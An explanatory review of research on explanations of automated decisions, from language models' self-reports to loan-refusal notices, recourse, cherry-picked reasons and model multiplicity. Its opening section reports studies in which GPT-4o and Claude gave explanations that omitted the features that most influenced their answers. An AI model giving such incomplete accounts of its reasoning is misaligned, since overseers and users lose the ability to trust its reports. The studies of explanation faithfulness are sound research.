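The scores are uncertain because there were so few questions. Claude's medical score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. All three models are also several generations old, so the scores are not a guide to current models.

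One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers, at 0.64, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03. The models usually declined to pick either man and said the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers deleted the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked one. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid judging people by social group, and that the explanations hid this.

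In a medical case, several features affected Claude's choice of treatment. The patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect, 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it. Claude almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10.

Like ablation, this method changes one feature at a time, so it can misjudge a model when features are redundant. If either of two test results would be enough for a diagnosis, each has a measured effect of about zero, and a model that truthfully cites both appears to be giving false reasons. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails for correlated features and propose changing several at once in future work. Some of the features that models cited despite little measured effect may therefore have influenced their decisions. However, redundancy can't explain the omissions, because it hides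 effects and GPT-4o left out a feature whose effect was clearly measured.

### Reporting the weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this measurement problem by giving models preferences that the researchers had chosen. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each compares options on five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, with a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. An option's score is the weighted sum of its features. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then used a further set of the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

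The stated weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the learned ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, since the weights were random and the same models scored about zero without the training that instilled them. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, which raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. This second round of training also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.7. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.8.

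These results are more encouraging than those of Matton and colleagues, partly because the tasks differ. Plunkett and colleagues asked for a number for every feature, whereas Matton and colleagues let the models choose which reasons to give. A model may be able to report a weight accurately when asked about it and still not mention it unprompted. Plunkett and colleagues also did not establish that the models were examining their own workings. Learning a preference may have also taught the models to describe it.

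A correlation of 0.75 is too low to reliably rank features that matter almost equally. If the errors in the stated weights follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would put two randomly chosen features in the right order about 77% of the time. For two features whose weights are only 6 points apart on the scale from −100 to 100, that falls to about 53%. An explanation that named the feature with the larger stated weight would sound equally confident in both cases.

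The same method could test near-ties. Researchers could train a model on the choices of someone who weighs all five features equally. They could then ask it for the main reason behind a choice between two options that differ by the same amount on every feature. An accurate answer would be that there was no main reason.

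## What a short list does for the people who receive it

"There was no main reason" can be an accurate explanation for refusing someone credit, but it leaves the applicant with no idea what to do next. The applicant may learn less about the model from an arbitrary list of four features but find it more useful. Its usefulness depends on whether the applicant wants to get a different decision next time, understand how the model works, learn what makes people likely to repay, or challenge the refusal.

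### Getting a different decision

Recourse, a refused person's ability to obtain a different decision by changing something, is the easiest of these to study, because researchers can change a file and run the model again. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, did this one feature at a time. They define a feature's responsiveness as

changes to the feature that bring approval / all changes to it that the person could make

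In the researchers' small example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. It would also approve them if they added a guarantor, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it. The researchers rule out only changes that are plainly impossible, and they count knock-on effects, such as a person getting two years older when their bank account does.

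Suppose scores on the invented scorecard can only go up. Any rise on any of Applicant A's features brings approval, so all eight features score 1, and A would do equally well whichever ones the lender named. Each of Applicant B's features scores 0, because changing only one of them is not enough. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning B that the features cannot be treated separately, instead of listing features to change one at a time. A US lender would still owe B specific reasons.

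They tested ordinary short lists on three public lending datasets. Each refused applicant's list named the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The table gives the results for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. All figures are percentages of refused applicants. A "working feature" is one that could get the applicant approved if it alone changed.

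| Dataset | One change is enough | Two or more needed | No change helps | SHAP list has a working feature | LIME list has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| German Credit | 74.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 53.2 | 34.5 |

On the FICO data, 59% of refused applicants could not have won approval by changing any single feature, so no method could have found such a feature for them. Among the applicants who could have, SHAP's lists named a feature whose change would have won approval in about 55% of cases, and LIME's lists did so in about 18%.

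One cause is that both methods often name things that people cannot change. In the German Credit model, people could change only nine of the 36 inputs. Leaving out inputs that people cannot change raised the share of SHAP lists with a working feature from 0% to 35% on that dataset, but only from 23% to 30% on FICO's.

These failures don't show that near-ties are common. SHAP measures how much each feature contributed to the output, and the feature that contributed by far the most may be one the applicant can't change. The study does contain some evidence about ties. Among people whom changing one feature could help, an average of about two features would have worked, counting at most four per person. For many of them, an arbitrary choice would have done no harm, as long as they could make whichever change the lender named.

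Even when a list names a feature that could win approval, applicants may not know how to change it. Cheon and colleagues repeated part of the test with a more complex model and exact amounts. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at any level below about 50%, or between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not at 55%. Another earned $4,100 a month and could win approval only by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained a feature that could bring approval by moving in the direction most people would expect and would keep working at any value past some threshold.

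A lender could instead choose which features to list by responsiveness, so that changing any one of them could get the applicant approved. But like any list of easy changes, this list would leave out fixed traits such as age, even if they contributed most to the refusal.

### When one true reason is not enough

Applicant A can act on any one of eight equal reasons because the refusal needed all of them. When each reason would have been enough alone, an applicant has to fix every one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing who have more than $100,000 in assets and own a home they could live in. The rules bar them on either ground, but a language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse again because of the home.

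Arunkumar V uses the relation between sufficient reasons and decision-changing sets to predict when this will happen. Changing the features in one sufficient reason can reverse a refusal only if that reason shares a feature with every other sufficient reason. The family's two reasons share no features, so changing those in only one of them is not enough. Applicant B's case is milder, because changing any two features is enough. B could not reverse the refusal by changing the only feature named in a one-feature notice. A notice that names four features gives B enough to reverse it, although B cannot tell from the names alone how many points to gain.

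The study covers seven sets of rules, four for access to software and three for US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid). In six sets, when a refusal had several sufficient reasons, correcting only one almost never reversed it. In the seventh, the reasons shared a feature, and correcting any one was enough. The figures come from counting every possible combination of facts once, so they don't measure how often real applicants are refused for several reasons.

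Arunkumar V then had 20 language models explain refusals in two to four sentences. When a refusal had several reasons and the explanation gave at least one of them in full, 37% of the time no change to the facts mentioned would have reversed the decision. Five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better than most of the others. For 92% to 99% of these refusals, they mentioned facts that the person could change to reverse the decision. Their average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more separate reasons.

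Asking for every rule behind the refusal improved results for all 14 models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. This is direct evidence for longer lists, at least where each reason is a rule that bars the applicant by itself. Asking three smaller models for the exact changes the person should make did not help. When Arunkumar V applied the changes these models proposed, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

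The failure is also hard to catch by checking whether the reasons are true. Language models acting as judges gave high marks for correctness to between 84% and 89% of the explanations, largely regardless of whether acting on them would work. When the best judge rated that instead, it scored a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time. A lender that checks its notices only for accuracy could miss the same fault.

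### Understanding the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough experiments on how many features people can use. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for every ordinary apartment in the test, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

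Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, which supports the usual argument for keeping explanations short. But when they made their own estimates, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced the apartment. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In the last experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. A later analysis of the first two experiments found that people who saw the eight-feature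 formula did worst overall, both at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

This result is a reason for caution about sending Applicant A the whole scorecard, but it does not show that A is better off with four of the eight features. The two-feature model worked because bathrooms and floor area predicted prices almost as well as all eight features did. In a near-tie, two features account for only a small part of the result, so someone who learned only those two would predict the lender's decisions badly. The participants were also using a model to make their own estimates, not receiving a decision about themselves.

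*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features shown affected how well people picked the more accurate of two models. Its estimate of the effect was close to zero, with a narrow margin of error. Shorter lists seem to help people predict what a model will do, but they may not help people judge how good it is.

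Lombrozo found that people prefer a single cause, but *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) found that people preferred the longer of two "even if" explanations in a study that included loan decisions. In one case, the shorter version was that the bank would still have rejected a customer if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. The longer version added "because your Age is 57". The two findings are compatible, since people who prefer a simple cause may still want a puzzling statement explained.

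"Even if" statements suit overdetermined refusals especially well. A lender could tell Applicant B, "Even if you had scored 10 for income, we would still have refused you, because your other seven scores add up to only 35." B would learn that income alone was not the problem, which no list of principal reasons conveys. But the study measured which feedback people considered more useful to the customer, not what they could do with it.

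A lender could also give a range of values that would bring approval instead of a single value. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared these two kinds of counterfactual explanation and measured how much participants relied on the system's output. Only ranges raised reliance significantly compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features, which is a reason to be cautious about lists that omit important features. But greater reliance is an improvement only when the system is right, and a range for income doesn't show that a change in employment would have worked just as well.

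### Learning about the world

A refused applicant may also conclude that the listed features cause people to default. Researchers make a similar inference. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42% treated the explanations as information about the data rather than the model. Some read a positive number as proof that a feature raises the outcome. Others took the ranking to show which features matter more in reality, or presented the top few as the most important influences. One such paper used SHAP values to say which smartphone features customers prefer.

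Ragodos and colleagues tested these readings on simulated data in which they knew each feature's true effect. SHAP and LIME often got the direction of the effect wrong, and did worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the outcome was a simple weighted sum of unrelated features and the model predicted it well.

For SHAP, the reason is easiest to see in a model that adds up features. If the features are unrelated, a feature's SHAP value is

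weight × (this person's value − the average value)

Suppose higher income makes people more likely to repay. Someone with a below-average income has a negative SHAP value for income, and a careless reader could conclude that income makes repayment less likely. Someone with an exactly average income has a value of zero, as if income did not matter.

The ranking misleads in the same way. In one of the earlier comparisons, Applicant A was 1.2 points below barely approved applicants on feature 1 and level with them on feature 6. So feature 1 tops A's list and feature 6 does not appear, even though a point on either adds the same amount to the total. The list shows how A differs from those applicants. It does not show which feature the scorecard weighs more heavily, let alone which one better predicts repayment.

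Dividing each SHAP value by the person's distance from the average removes much of this error. Ragodos and colleagues also had some success averaging explanations from several accurate models, but neither method fully solved the problem. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test by other means.

Interpreting one model correctly can still give a misleading picture of the world if other models fit the data about as well. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used records of California wildfires to estimate how much of the risk of extreme fire growth is due to climate change. Their most accurate model gave an estimate of 32%. Other models whose error was at most 1% higher gave estimates from −11% to 48%. A negative value would mean that climate change had made such growth less likely, which the researchers consider physically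 implausible. Requiring the models to pass further accuracy checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%.

Ragodos and colleagues studied published research, so their 42% figure is not an estimate of how many loan applicants make the same mistake. Applicants have less training in statistics, but they may care less about what causes defaults in general.

### Contesting a decision

Adverse action notices exist partly to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues add that they mainly target direct discrimination, where a lender treats people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. But when several features matter almost equally, a lender can leave such a trait out of the notice without lying. Barocas and colleagues worry about this power to omit reasons in general, and recent work shows that it is hard to police.

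*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, Bob, who tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had had €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have told her that instead. The researchers define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not rank first under the provider's real rule.

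By that definition, choosing among exact ties is not cherry-picking. Ties have to be broken somehow, and Hinns and colleagues accept that any rule for doing so is arbitrary, though they take frequent ties as a sign that the ranking rule is too crude. Suppose one of Applicant A's eight features is a stand-in for sex. Half of the possible four-feature lists leave that feature out, so an auditor can't infer anything from its absence from A's notice. If the lender chose at random each time, the feature would be missing from ten such notices in a row only about one time in a thousand, so an auditor who never saw it across many tied refusals might become suspicious. But the lender could answer that it always lists tied features in the order of its application form. If the stand-in is at the bottom of the form, it will never appear in these notices, even though the lender has followed a fixed rule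 and made no false statement.

The lender can also choose its ranking rule after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues describe a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Of five sets of changes that would get her loan approved, the one that alters the fewest features is to earn €28,000 and be a man. The one closest to her application in straight-line distance is to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be a year older. Both ranking rules are standard, so a lender who prefers not to mention gender can use the second. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) warns that lenders have a reason to exploit such choices whenever their interests differ from the applicant's. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a bank that discards every explanation revealing an illegal use of gender.

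Hinns and colleagues found that auditors would rarely notice cherry-picked explanations, often even when they had full access to the procedure. Honest explanations already vary so much with the method and its settings that cherry-picked ones do not stand out on the usual measures of quality. They therefore recommend setting the procedure in advance rather than trying to detect abuse afterwards.

People can miss a suspicious feature even when an explanation names it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether borrowers would repay, with help from a model they had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly, while the other used the applicant's university and marked down women's colleges. Explanations that showed how each feature affected the prediction helped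 people notice the first kind of bias but not the second. In both versions, explanations also made people more likely to accept the biased predictions.

Telling participants that the model was biased, and which universities were linked to women, made them more aware of the indirect bias and made their decisions fairer. An applicant would need the same sort of information, and even a complete list of features does not provide it.

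A lender with a stronger motive could choose the model itself. Chou and colleagues trained thousands of models on each of four public datasets, kept those whose error was at most 1% above that of a normally chosen model, and counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the decision. They found 12.8% of people on FICO's data and 48.5% on German Credit, although the German Credit test covered only 200 people. Several further checks on accuracy and fairness lowered these shares to 9.3% and 35.0%. The researchers could also reverse almost any one person's decision, and leave everyone else's unchanged, by directly editing a trained model's internal numbers.

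An auditor with the training data and code would discover the editing. The search is much harder to catch, because the chosen model does result from the code and data the lender hands over. Only a search plan registered in advance would expose it. Chou and colleagues examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in fields including credit scoring, and found no field that requires such a plan. For models in regular use, they recommend keeping dated versions so that a dispute concerns the model that made the decision.

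If a lender picked its model this way, the notice could be entirely truthful, and the four listed reasons could be the most important ones in that model. Chou and colleagues searched for models that changed a decision, not for models that kept the decision and changed the reasons. The second search would probably often succeed too, because retraining easily reorders correlated features. None of these studies examined whether real lenders choose models this way.

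### The missing experiment

No study seems to have given people a notice about a near-tie and measured how they interpreted it, so we don't know whether readers assume that unlisted features mattered less. Arunkumar V did include readers, but they were simulated by language models.

In an experiment using the invented scorecard, participants could take the place of Applicant A, Applicant B, or a third person with 6 points on seven features and 0 on the eighth. The third person's total is 42, and only the eighth feature could bring approval by itself. Each participant would receive one of four notices at random: a list of four features, the same list with a sentence saying whether the unlisted features mattered as much, a statement of how many points were missing and the fewest features that could supply them, or the complete scorecard.

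The researchers would then ask participants how much the unlisted features had mattered. If people with the plain list gave the same answer for Applicant A as for the third person, the list would be hiding the tie. Participants would also predict the decision for a neighbour with slightly different scores, and say which features they thought made people default. To test recourse, the researchers would give participants a limited budget to spend on raising their scores before reapplying. To test whether participants could contest the decision, the researchers would make one feature an obvious stand-in for sex and see who objected. Detecting a rise in successful reapplications from 50% to 60% would take just under 400 people per notice for each type of applicant.

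People playing the role of applicants may read more carefully than people who have just been refused a loan, so a lender would eventually have to try this with real applicants. It could randomly send each rejected applicant one of two lawful versions of its notice and compare how many people in each group correct an error, complain, or reapply and succeed. It should also track how well the successful reapplicants repay, because some may have changed a feature that raises their score without making them better able to afford the loan.
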